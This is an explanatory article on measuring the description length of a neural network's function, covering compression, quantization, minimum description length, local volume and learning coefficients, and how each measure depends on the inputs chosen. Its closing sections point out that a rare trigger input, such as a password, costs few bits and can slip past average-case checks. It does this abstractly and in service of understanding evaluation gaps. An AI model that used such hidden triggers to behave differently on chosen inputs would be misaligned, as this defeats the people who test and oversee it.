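# How the description length of a neural network's function depends on the inputs that count

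## What is the description length of a neural network's function?

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. An engineer chooses the network's layout (how many layers, how many units in each, and how they connect), and training then adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. An image classifier takes pixels and returns a probability for each label. A language model takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After training, the layout and weights together determine the output for every possible input, including inputs nobody will ever try.

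The description length of a neural network's function is the number of bits in a message from which a receiver can rebuild the function, exactly or within a stated tolerance. Researchers use the length of the shortest such message to measure the function's complexity. The network's weight file is one message that works. Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, and its file takes up 141 gigabytes. That size is only an upper bound on the shortest message, because many other weight settings compute the same function or nearly the same one, and some take far fewer bits to write down.

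### Many weight files, one function

Consider a network with one hidden layer, meaning a row of units (neurons) between input and output. It computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights going into neuron j, aⱼ are the weights coming out, and σ is a fixed bend in the line called the activation function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out two changes that leave f alone. Swapping two neurons along with all their weights only reorders the sum. And if σ is the common ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, then doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones cancels out.

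Exploiting these exact symmetries saves little. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! possible orderings, so a file that records one of them uses log₂(1,000!), or about 8,500, bits on an arbitrary choice. The freedom to rescale makes roughly one more number per neuron redundant. But if the layer has a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, its two million weights take 32 million bits at 16 bits each. The big savings have to come from statistical regularities in the weights and from weight settings that compute nearly the same function.

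Whether two networks compute the same function depends on which inputs count. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) defines two networks as functionally equivalent when their outputs match across a stated domain. A ReLU neuron whose total input is negative everywhere in the domain outputs zero there, so deleting it doesn't change the function on that domain, though the neuron might be active on an input from outside. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), Zhao, Walters and Yu also describe looser equivalences, in which changes to the weights preserve outputs on one batch of data or preserve only an average over a distribution. They warn that networks related only by such an average may behave differently on data from another distribution. In their example of a linear network, any change to the weight matrix that preserves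 the output at the mean input also preserves the average output, because the changes in output on individual inputs cancel.

### Exact and lossy descriptions

An exact description of a network's function lets the receiver reproduce every output. The minimum length of such a description is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can find that length in general, so measuring a network gives an upper bound that depends on the code used.

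The bound can be very loose. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) show this in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* with the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They trained one transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) from random weights, with an objective that penalised description length, and built another by hand with a compiler. Both got every training example right. Under the same coding scheme, the trained network's weights took about 2.8 million bits to encode and the hand-built network's about 870. The two also computed different functions, since outside the range of the training data the hand-built network stayed at 100% accuracy and the trained one fell to 60%. A short rule therefore fit the training examples, but the optimiser did not find it.

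Lossless compression can shrink the weights of real language models by about a third. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) examines the 16-bit format in which most such models store their weights. Eight of the 16 bits hold an exponent, but only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur, some far more often than others, so each exponent carries only about 2.6 bits of information. Giving shorter codes to the more frequent exponents reduces the average to about 11 bits per weight and leaves the model's outputs bit-for-bit identical. Llama-3.3-70B shrinks from 141 to 96 gigabytes. The compressed file still describes one particular set of weights, and the function they compute may have a much shorter description.

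Shortening the description further means accepting errors. A lossy description requires a *distortion* d(x), which measures how much the outputs of the original and rebuilt networks differ on input x, and a *tolerance* ε, the largest distortion that still counts as adequate. It also requires a rule for combining the distortions on different inputs, and two such rules matter here. P denotes an input distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible input.

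- The *average-case length* is the length of the shortest description whose distortion, averaged over P, is at most ε.
- The *all-input length* is the length of the shortest description whose distortion is at most ε on every input in a stated domain.

An average cannot exceed a maximum, so for inputs drawn from that domain the average-case length is never the longer of the two.

For networks that output probabilities, the usual distortion is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original assigns probabilities p(y) to the possible outputs and the compressed copy assigns q(y), then

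KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log (p(y)/q(y)).

The divergence is in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the copy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is then 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.2), or about 0.05 bits. It is zero only when the distributions agree, it changes if p and q are swapped, and it is infinite if the copy rules out a token that the original allows. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), which compares measures of fidelity for compressed language models, caps the penalty for a missing token so that one such token adds a lot to the sum without dominating it.

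Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) show how much the tolerance matters in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*. They set a standard of fidelity and then searched for the fewest bits that met it. A copy of Llama-3.3-70B whose next-token probabilities were almost indistinguishable from the original's needed 6.55 bits per weight, while a copy that only had to keep about 99% of the original's benchmark scores needed 3.59. Across four models, the stricter standard took 5.0 to 6.6 bits per weight and the looser one 3.3 to 4.7. The same network therefore has description lengths of 16, 11, 6.55 and 3.59 bits per weight, depending on what counts as adequate. They measured KL divergence and token agreement as averages over positions in calibration data, the sample of inputs a compression method uses to decide which errors matter.

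### Quantization and pruning on four weights

Lossy compression relies mainly on two operations. *Quantization* rounds weights to a small set of values, and *pruning* sets some weights to zero so that they need no storage. A row of four weights, 0.70, −0.32, 0.04 and −0.58, can illustrate both. At 16 bits per weight, the row takes 64 bits.

Quantizing this row to 4 bits per weight means dividing each weight by a step size, here 0.1, and rounding to whole numbers, which gives 7, −3, 0 and −6. The receiver multiplies these by the step size and gets 0.70, −0.30, 0 and −0.60. The four whole numbers take 16 bits. The step size takes another 16, but a group of 128 weights typically shares one step size, so this row's share is half a bit and its total is 16.5 bits.

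The row can be pruned with the "2:4" pattern that NVIDIA built into its chips, which keeps two weights of every four. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest rule, which is to drop the two weights smallest in magnitude and then train the network again to repair the damage. In this row, 0.70 and −0.58 remain. The description must also include a 2-bit position for each, so the row takes 32 + 4 = 36 bits, more than half the original number even though half the weights are gone. Pruning and rounding together take 8 bits for values, 4 for positions and half a bit for the step size.

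The row computes its output by multiplying each weight by the matching entry of the input and adding up the results. Suppose the input is A = (1, 0, 1, 1) 999 times in 1,000 and B = (0, 5, 0, 0) once in 1,000. The distortion is the absolute error in the output.

| Message | Rebuilt row | Bits | Error on A | Error on B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, −0.32, 0.04, −0.58 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
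| Quantized | 0.70, −0.30, 0, −0.60 | 16.5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| Pruned | 0.70, 0, 0, −0.58 | 36 | 0.04 | 1.60 | 0.042 |
| Pruned and quantized | 0.70, 0, 0, −0.60 | 12.5 | 0.06 | 1.60 | 0.062 |

With a tolerance of 0.1 on the average error, the 12.5-bit message is adequate and is the shortest of the four. If the error on each input must be within 0.1, that message fails because it loses the row's response to B entirely, and the shortest adequate message has 16.5 bits. The pruned row has the lowest average error of the three compressed versions, but its output for B is completely wrong.

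The toy example makes pruning look better on the common input than it is in practice. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) found that wherever the hardware supports a lower precision, switching to it gives better accuracy and speed than adding the 2:4 pattern. Each extra bit of precision halves the rounding error, but giving the remaining weights more bits never restores what the dropped weights contributed. Two of the most widely used software packages for running compressed language models removed 2:4 support in 2026.

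### Two-part codes and the origin of the idea

The practice of counting a model's bits comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. A sender and a receiver both hold a set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and only the sender holds the correct labels y₁, …, yₙ. With a *two-part code* the sender first transmits a model M, then whatever the receiver still needs in order to recover the labels:

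L(M) + L(data given M) = L(M) − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

A label to which the model gives probability ½ takes one more bit to send, and a label given probability near 1 takes almost none. The best model minimises the total number of bits for the weights and labels, so extra detail in the weights is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds. If the labels come from the original network and the sender codes them with a compressed copy, the average number of extra bits per label, compared with using the original to code them, is the KL divergence between the two networks.

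In 1993 Hinton and van Camp applied this to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They argued that sending every weight to the same fine precision is "a terrible waste of bits", because a network often predicts just as well when some of its weights are very imprecise. So they trained a bell curve for each weight instead of a single value. A wide curve reduces the bits needed to send the weight but adds noise to the predictions, which increases the bits needed to send the labels.

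The description length of a weight is calculated using a method called "bits back". The sender uses random bits to pick a precise value for the weight from the bell curve learned in training, then transmits that value with a code based on a second bell curve that both sides agreed on beforehand. This takes many bits. But once the receiver also has the labels, it can rerun the training, recover the sender's curve, and work out the random bits that picked the value. Those recovered bits are subtracted from the total, so the net description length of the weight is the KL divergence between the trained curve and the agreed one.

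Hinton and van Camp tested the method on predicting how effective certain peptide molecules are, with 521 weights and only 105 training cases. The best of five runs had 0.286 times the squared error of always guessing the mean. The same network scored 0.967 with no penalty on its weights and 0.317 with ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights. However, they also reported that the solution with the shortest total description was useless, because it ignored its inputs and guessed the mean. Newer measures, including the local volume and the learning coefficient, also use their idea that less precise weights take fewer bits to describe. These measures derive a code length from how much a trained network's weights can vary without much changing its behaviour.

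In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) asked whether deep networks compress their training labels when the description of the network is included in the total. They used two standard ten-class image collections, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs). Their figures for two-part codes count only the weights, so the full code lengths are at least that large.

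| How the sender codes the labels | MNIST, kilobits | CIFAR-10, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| No model, all ten labels equally likely | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part code, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part code, compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Bell-curve weights, after Hinton and van Camp | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.10 | 45.3 |

Both kinds of two-part code did worse than sending the labels with no model. The shortest code was the *prequential code*, which sends no weights. The sender codes the first few labels as if all ten classes were equally likely, and both sides train a network on them. The sender uses that network to code the next block of labels, both sides retrain, and the process repeats until all the labels are sent. The receiver can then train on the full set and get the same network as the sender. The length of a description always depends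 on what the receiver already has, and a few thousand bits suffice here only because the receiver has the images, the training program and the random seed.

Blier and Ollivier subtracted the code length of the labels under the finished network from the prequential length, and treated the difference as the information in the network's weights. Their argument was informal, since the message encodes only labels, not weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of it in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. They showed that, on average, this difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, under a code suited to the weights that the training method tends to produce.

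### Rare inputs and long behaviour

All these lengths depend on a collection of inputs. An input is *typical* if it belongs to a kind that is common under P, and *rare* if it belongs to a kind that has little probability under P. Rarity is defined by kind because any particular photograph has almost no chance of turning up. An *adversarial* input is one that somebody has found by searching for inputs that make the network fail. It may look ordinary, and its probability under P is a poor guide to how often it will appear when an opponent chooses the inputs.

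Behaviour on rare inputs does not necessarily take many bits to describe, so a short description can include it. "If the text contains this 64-bit password, unlock" takes 64 bits plus a short instruction, even though random text would practically never trigger it. The 870-bit parity network handles strings unlike any in its training data without extra bits, because the rule that covers the common strings covers those too.

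A function can require a very long description even on common inputs. Suppose someone assigns random labels to the 60,000 MNIST digits, all of which are ordinary digits. Blier and Ollivier show by a counting argument that almost no such labelling has a code noticeably shorter than the full 199 kilobits. The argument covers every possible code, with or without a neural network.

A shorter description of a network may still preserve its rare behaviour, but a low average distortion doesn't show that it does. Evaluations of language models often have the same gap, because *perplexity*, the standard score for how well a model predicts running text, is an average that common patterns dominate. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) studies rounding the numbers that pass between a model's layers. This leaves the stored weights unchanged but raises the same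 problem of judging errors. With tuned settings, perplexity got 6 to 16% worse, while accuracy on factual questions answered from memory fell by 10 to 23%. The damage was mostly to recall of rarely seen facts and retrieval of details from the supplied text. Anyone who states a description length for a network's function has already decided, perhaps without noticing, which of these losses to count, so whether a short description is adequate depends on which inputs matter.

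## Where does the input distribution enter the measures in use?

Every measure researchers use for a network's description length depends on a choice of inputs. Some measures average over a data distribution, and others use a training sample or a finite test set. Changing the inputs can change the measured length even when the network stays the same.

### Errors averaged over data

*Rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1959, gives the fewest bits that can convey a message when the receiver tolerates a stated average error. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Rate Distortion For Model Compression*, applied it to the weights of a network. They define the distortion between the weights w and a rebuilt copy ŵ as

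d(w, ŵ) = E_X ‖f_w(X) − f_ŵ(X)‖²,

where E_X is an average over inputs X drawn from the data. For classifiers they replace the squared error with a measure such as the KL divergence. The fewest bits for an average distortion of D is then

R(D) = min I(W; Ŵ), over all compression schemes with E[d(W, Ŵ)] ≤ D.

The mutual information I(W; Ŵ) is the average number of bits that the copy Ŵ carries about the original W. Gao and colleagues treat W as a random draw from a population of trained networks, so R(D) is an average-case length and only a guide for any single network. X enters R(D) through d.

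A linear model shows exactly what X does. Let the output be w·x, where the inputs have mean zero and no correlation with one another, and the weights are independent draws from bell curves. Write vᵢ for the variance of input i and sᵢ for the variance of its weight. The result that Gao and colleagues proved then means that the shortest code spends

½ log₂(vᵢsᵢ / μ) bits on weight i if vᵢsᵢ is larger than μ, and no bits otherwise.

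Here μ is an error allowance, the same for every weight, and the tolerance D determines its size.

Suppose two weights each have variance 1 and the allowance is 0.01. If the first input is always +1 or −1, its variance is 1 and its weight gets 3.3 bits. If the second input is +5 or −5 once in 1,000 times and zero otherwise, its variance is 0.025 (25/1,000) and its weight gets 0.7 bits. If the second input is active only once in 10,000 times, its variance drops to 0.0025, which is below the allowance, so its weight gets no bits and the receiver sets it to zero. The copy then leaves out that input's whole contribution, typically about 5, whenever the input is active. Variance grows with the square of an input's size, so a larger input can be rarer before its weight gets no bits, but for any fixed size there is some frequency below which this happens.

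Real networks are not linear, so Gao and colleagues use an approximation that holds for small changes to the weights:

d(w, ŵ) ≈ (w − ŵ)ᵀ I_w (w − ŵ), with I_w = E_X[∇f_w(X) ∇f_w(X)ᵀ].

The gradient ∇f_w(X) lists how strongly the output on input X responds to each weight, and I_w averages the pairwise products of those responses over the data. If a weight affects the output only on inputs absent from the data, all its entries in I_w are zero, and a compression method that minimises this expression can change the weight freely. Gao and colleagues proved that minimising it gives the best possible pruning and quantization for a simple ReLU network. Their proof also assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with uncorrelated components.

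### Errors checked on a sample

Compression also offers an explanation of why networks with far more weights than training examples do well on new data. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, start from a trained classifier f, which gives every label y a score f(x)[y]. They count f as compressible if some classifier g from a simpler class satisfies

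|f(x)[y] − g(x)[y]| ≤ γ for every input x in S and every label y,

where S is the training set and γ is the tolerance. This definition has no average in it. It limits the worst error, so the length of the shortest such g is an all-input length, but the domain contains only the training inputs.

Suppose g has q adjustable numbers with r possible values each, and S has m examples. Arora and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

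L₀(g) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + O(√(q log r / m)).

The left side is the share of new examples that g misclassifies. The first term on the right is the share of training examples on which f's score for the correct label is not more than γ above the highest other score. Writing down g takes q log₂ r bits.

The proof is a counting argument. There are only r^q possible versions of g, and the chance that any particular one does much better on m random examples than on the distribution they came from shrinks exponentially with m. So if q log r is much smaller than m, it is unlikely that any of them does.

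The inputs enter this result twice, because the definition constrains g on S and the conclusion covers only new inputs from the distribution that produced S. The conclusion is about g alone. Arora and colleagues point out that f and g need only agree on the training set, so a guarantee for g does not carry over to f unless someone shows that the two perform similarly across the whole domain, a step they left for future work.

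Their bound is also comparatively small because it relies on the sample. Earlier bounds assumed that every layer magnifies an error by the largest factor possible for any input. Arora and colleagues instead measured how errors fade as real training images pass through the layers of VGG-19, an image classifier they trained on CIFAR-10. Their formula gives the twelfth layer about 22,700 effective parameters, or 1% of its actual 2.36 million. It gives the sixth layer 3.5 million, which is more than the 590,000 weights that layer has. The tightest earlier bound was about 10¹⁵ for the whole network. All these figures omit constants and factors for depth, so they show which layers compress well but don't give usable bit counts.

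The stability conditions behind this calculation have to hold on every training image. Arora and colleagues note that one can drop the images that violate them, a fraction ζ of the training set, and add ζ to the error bound. This tightens the bound when only a few images violate the conditions, but the dropped images no longer constrain the compressed network.

Yang and colleagues returned to the link between compression and performance on new data. Their measure is the *regret*, which Blier and Ollivier had computed as the prequential code length minus the code length of the labels under the finished network. The training inputs enter this measure because the code for the weights depends on the images, which the sender and receiver both already have. There is no tolerance, since the receiver ends up with exactly the sender's weights.

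Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different depths and training settings, the correlation between the regret and the gap between test and training error was 0.92. An estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set had a correlation of only 0.08 with the same gap. For 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the regret's correlation with the gap was again above 0.9. These are good results for a quantity that needs no test data, but the test images came from the same collections as the training images.

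The accompanying guarantee is much weaker. It covers m + n labelled examples split at random into a training set and a test set, so it applies to one finite test set and not to new draws from a distribution. The code in the proof must also record which examples went into training, which takes log₂ C(m+n, m) bits, where C(m+n, m) is the number of possible splits. Because of these extra bits, the guarantee for deterministic training never rules out a test error of 100%, however small the regret. The bound depends on the description only through its length and its training error, and a description that long could specify the split and then label every training example correctly and every test example wrongly. The evidence that regret predicts test error comes from the correlations.

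### The share of random weights that do the job

Other measures are based on V, the fraction of random weight draws that give a network that behaves acceptably. If a sender and receiver share a long list of random draws, the sender can describe such a network by giving the position of the first acceptable draw. That position is typically around 1/V, so it takes about log₂(1/V) bits to write down. Behaviour that more weight settings produce therefore has a shorter description. V depends on the inputs used to test whether a network behaves acceptably.

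Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, use the strictest test, which is that the network must compute the function f exactly:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ.

Here p(θ) is the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn, and the bracket is 1 if the weights θ compute f and 0 if they don't. The function f is only a list of labels, each 0 or 1, for the training set and a finite test set. Mingard and colleagues keep only networks that label every training example correctly, so each function can be written as a string of 0s and 1s with one digit per test example.

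They describe this as a coarse-graining of the functions on the full input space, and need it to estimate probabilities by sampling. For each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often each string came up. If they had compared the networks on every possible image, they would hardly ever have found the same function twice.

Adding one example to the test set splits each function into two, whose probabilities add up to the original function's probability. The length −log₂ P(f) therefore never falls as the test set grows, and it rises unless the label on the new example was already certain. Two networks that differ only on inputs outside the test set count as the same function, so they have the same length.

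The main finding of Mingard and colleagues, on image, text and radar data, is that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, reaches a function about as often as random sampling would if one kept only the samples that fit the training data. Among the functions that fit the training labels, the probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a tiny fraction of the functions, which were simple and made few test errors, had most of the probability. A hundred orders of magnitude is a difference of 332 bits. These results are strong evidence that training favours simple behaviour, but behaviour here means only how a function labels one test set.

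Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, replace exact agreement with a tolerance. Around trained weights θ they define a neighbourhood of weights θ′ that satisfy

E_x[KL(f(x; θ) ‖ f(x; θ′))] < ε, with x drawn from a dataset.

The neighbourhood of θ includes only weights that can be reached from θ in a straight line without exceeding the tolerance along the way. The *local volume* is the probability that weights drawn from the initialisation distribution land in this neighbourhood. Its negative logarithm is a description length, which the paper connects to the "bits back" code of Hinton and van Camp.

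Their main example is Pythia 31M, a small open language model with about 31 million weights. With a tolerance of 0.01 nats, they put its local volume at about 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸). Each factor of ten adds 3.32 bits to the description length, so the length is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. The dataset in this calculation was 20 text sequences totaling 10,926 tokens.

An ordinary file uses 32 bits per weight, so 39 bits per weight is far above the minimum. The excess comes from the way Scherlis and Belrose estimate volume. They pick a random direction in weight space, search along it for the distance at which the average KL divergence reaches the tolerance, and raise that distance to the power n, where n is the number of weights. They repeat this for many directions, average the results and multiply by a known constant. In principle the average is correct, but nearly all of it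 comes from rare directions in which the neighbourhood extends very far, and a sample of a thousand directions misses them.

Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, because volume depends on the product of the radii. But a random direction mixes short and long axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the boundary to about 1.4. Estimating the volume from such directions therefore overstates the description length by log₂(10/1.4) ≈ 2.8 bits per weight.

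The estimate has at most a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of overstating the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ or more, and a factor of that size hardly matters when the volume has hundreds of millions of zeros after the decimal point. The estimate is therefore a reliable lower bound on the volume and a loose upper bound on the description length. Scherlis and Belrose tightened it by sampling more often from directions that looked flat in the optimiser's training statistics. They say it is still unclear how close the result is to the true volume.

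The smallest network in Scherlis and Belrose's experiments has 4,810 weights and reads images of handwritten digits. They computed the KL divergence on 773 images, and several pixels were not lit in any of them. The weights leading from those pixels are always multiplied by zero, so they can take any value without affecting the average divergence. The neighbourhood's ordinary geometric volume would be infinite in those directions, so Scherlis and Belrose use probability under the starting distribution instead. Any random draw of those weights is acceptable, so they contribute log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The resulting description does not specify them, so the output on an image that lights one of those pixels depends partly on chance.

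Even on the 773 images, the tolerance limits only the average difference between the copy and the original. If the copy matches the original exactly on 772 of them, it can differ by up to 7.7 nats on the remaining one. It could then give a probability of about 1 in 2,300 to a label to which the original gave probability 1.

### How fast the volume shrinks

Local volume depends on the tolerance as well as on the inputs. The *learning coefficient*, λ, removes the first dependence by describing how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the weights make the same predictions. If V(ε) is the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

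V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(k−1),

where c is a constant and k, the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction. Apart from that correction, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ and so adds λ bits to the description. In a model with d weights and no redundancy, λ is d/2. Redundancy makes it smaller.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to message length. They consider n data points drawn independently from a distribution q that the network is able to represent exactly. They proved that a two-part code exists whose length exceeds that of the ideal code, the one a sender could use who knew q, by

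λ log n − (k − 1) log log n + a bounded amount.

The proof builds the code as follows:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, spaced so that everything the network can represent lies within a KL divergence of ε from some entry.
2. They give each entry a code of length log(Vol(W)/V), where Vol(W) is the volume of the whole weight space and V is the volume of weights that come within ε of the entry. Entries that many weight settings can reach get short codes.
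3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, sends the code for the nearest entry on the list, and then sends the data coded with that entry. Using the nearest entry in place of the true distribution adds roughly nε to the message.
4. They make ε proportional to 1/n. A coarser list would lengthen the data part by more than it saved on the model, and a finer one would spend bits on distinctions that n data points cannot reveal. Substituting this ε into the volume law gives λ log n.

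For a million data points, log₂ n is about 20. A model with 1,000 weights and no redundancy has a λ of 500, so it takes about 10,000 bits to describe well enough. If redundancy reduces λ to 50, about 1,000 bits are enough.

The inputs enter through q, since the loss that defines V(ε) is an average over q. In a model without redundancy, λ is d/2 for any data, but Urdshals and colleagues stress that in neural networks even a small change in the data distribution can drastically change the geometry on which λ depends. They also regard the assumption that data points are independent as a severe weakness for language. Treating each full-length chunk of training text as one data point partly avoids this problem, but the theory doesn't yet cover fine-tuning or what a model can do when prompted.

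The loss-based tolerance is also looser than the one Scherlis and Belrose use. Two networks can have the same average loss but make different mistakes. The two-part code can treat them as interchangeable, while a KL divergence from the original network would distinguish them.

To relate λ to quantization, Urdshals and colleagues compare volumes. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing h confines them to a cell of volume about h^d, and if that cell is to fit among the acceptable weights, its volume can't exceed V(ε). This less formal argument gives a requirement of about

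(λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

They tested the relationship on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at many points during training. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of levels per weight that kept the rise in loss to 0.5, a generous tolerance that multiplies perplexity by about 1.6. They estimated λ on text from the Pile, the models' training data. Over the checkpoint ranges they fitted, the required number of levels rose almost linearly with λ, with an R² of at least 0.98.

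That figure is weak evidence because both quantities rise during training. Plotting the number of levels against the training step gave similar curves, so the fit does little to distinguish λ from anything else that grows during training. The absolute values are also far off. The estimates of λ were in the hundreds, and with a λ of 500, 14 million weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives about 0.00004 bits per weight. The quantized language models that Helcig and colleagues tested needed more than 3. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that such values are unrealistic and depend on the estimator's settings. For now, the experiments support using λ to rank checkpoints of one model, but not to count bits.

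Scherlis and Belrose get a much larger exponent. When they varied the tolerance for Pythia 31M, the local volume shrank roughly as ε^(n/2), where n is again the number of weights. The exponent is therefore about 15 million, tens of thousands of times the estimates of λ for the same family of models. They suspect that the difference comes from using KL divergence instead of loss, or from measuring volume with a bell-curve distribution. If so, the two groups disagree mainly about which changes in behaviour to count. But the true values are unknown for models of this size, so neither estimator can be checked against them, and estimation error could explain some of the gap.

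### A coefficient with the data as an argument

Most of these measures leave the choice of inputs in the background. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, make it an explicit argument. Their version of the coefficient takes trained weights w*, a chosen part V of the network, and any data distribution q′:

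λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂[vol(t/2) / vol(t)] as t goes to 0.

Here vol(t) is the volume of nearby settings of the weights in V that change the loss on q′ by less than t, with the rest of the network held fixed. The coefficient is the number of extra bits needed to specify those weights when the permitted change in loss halves. The distribution q′ can differ from the training distribution.

They applied it to a small transformer with two layers of *attention heads*, components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. Two of its heads are *induction heads*, which continue repeated sequences: after "A B" has appeared, they make "B" a more likely prediction when "A" appears again. The two heads had almost the same coefficient on the training distribution at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher coefficient than the other on code from GitHub.

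Wang and colleagues then checked this difference without the coefficient, by disabling each head in turn and finding where the model's predictions got worse. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, those places more often involved punctuation and special characters. The coefficient on code therefore reflected a real difference between the heads that was not visible on the training distribution.

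The choice of q′ can also isolate one kind of behaviour. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used a one-layer transformer to generate the data, so that q′ contained only the simple patterns such a model can learn. Early in training, the coefficients on this data were close to those on the full training distribution. Later they fell below them, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the heads replacing some simple patterns with more complex ones. They trust the ordering of their estimates more than the values. The method also assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is hard to verify even for the training data.

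Each row of this table gives a measure, the test that a description or set of weights must pass, and the inputs on which it must pass.

| Measure | Tolerance | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-distortion function (Gao and colleagues) | Average squared error or divergence of at most D | Data distribution of X |
| Compression bound (Arora and colleagues) | Every score within γ | Every training input; the conclusion covers new inputs from the same distribution |
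| Prequential regret (Yang and colleagues) | None; the receiver recovers the same weights | Training inputs, which both sides already hold |
| Probability of a function (Mingard and colleagues) | Identical labels | Training set and a finite test set |
| Local volume (Scherlis and Belrose) | Average KL divergence below ε, usually 0.01 nats | A dataset, such as 773 digit images or 20 text sequences |
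| Learning coefficient (Urdshals and colleagues) | Excess loss going to zero; a rise of 0.5 in the main quantization tests | Data distribution q; the Pile for the estimates |
| Refined learning coefficient (Wang and colleagues) | Change in loss going to zero | Any chosen distribution q′, such as GitHub code |

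## How far apart can the lengths for typical inputs and for all inputs be?

A small example illustrates the gap between the average-case and all-input lengths. Suppose a function reads 20 bits and outputs one bit. On all but 100 of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, it follows a short rule, such as "output the last bit". On the other 100, chosen at random, it outputs the opposite of what the rule gives.

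A message that reproduces the function on every input has to identify the exceptions. Their order doesn't matter, so the list takes

log₂ C(2²⁰, 100) ≈ 100 × 20 − log₂(100!) ≈ 2,000 − 525 = 1,475 bits.

As with random labels, a better code would rarely help much, because it can shorten the message by more than 10 bits for fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the possible sets of exceptions.

Now suppose that P gives every input the same probability and that the tolerance is an error rate of 0.0001. The exceptions make up only 0.000095 of the inputs, so the short rule is adequate without them. The two lengths then differ by about 1,475 bits.

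With one-bit outputs, the difference between the two lengths is limited, because an adequate average-case description becomes exact if we add a list of the inputs it gets wrong. At this error rate, the list has at most 104 entries and takes about 1,530 bits. The limit grows quickly with the number of inputs and is about 1.6 million bits for 30-bit inputs. A trained network's weight file also limits the difference, because it reproduces every output. For Llama-3.3-70B, the difference cannot exceed 96 gigabytes, the size of its losslessly compressed weight file.

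### Rare inputs can be cheap to describe

A single exception, triggered by one particular 20-bit pattern, is 100 times rarer than the original 100 exceptions together and takes far fewer bits to describe. Like the 64-bit password, it adds only the bits of its pattern and a short instruction, a few dozen bits in all. The table gives the number of bits needed to identify several sets of exceptions, not counting the short instruction each also needs.

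| Exceptions | Share of all inputs | Bits to identify them |
|---|---|---|
| One input | 0.0001% | 20 |
| The 64 inputs that begin with a given 14 bits | 0.006% | 14 |
| 100 arbitrary inputs | 0.0095% | 1,475 |
| Every input that begins with a 1 | 50% | 1 |
| An arbitrary half of the inputs | 50% | about 1,049,000 |

Rarity and length are therefore independent. Exceptions take many bits when they have no pattern, whether they are rare or common.

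The number of extra bits is also a poor measure of how much the behaviour changes, because those bits only have to specify when the exception applies. If the function produced text instead of a single bit, the exception could switch it to a way of responding that it already uses elsewhere, and the message would hardly grow. Two functions whose lengths differ by 30 bits can respond in opposite ways to the same input, and anyone who knows the pattern can supply that input whenever they like.

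### What a small average permits

The average KL divergence can also stay small despite a large change on a few inputs, as with the 773 digit images. At the same tolerance of 0.01 nats, a change of 20 nats is allowed if it affects fewer than 1 input in 2,000 and the copy matches the original everywhere else, because 20/2,000 = 0.01. A change of that size can lower a label's probability from 1 to about 2 in a billion.

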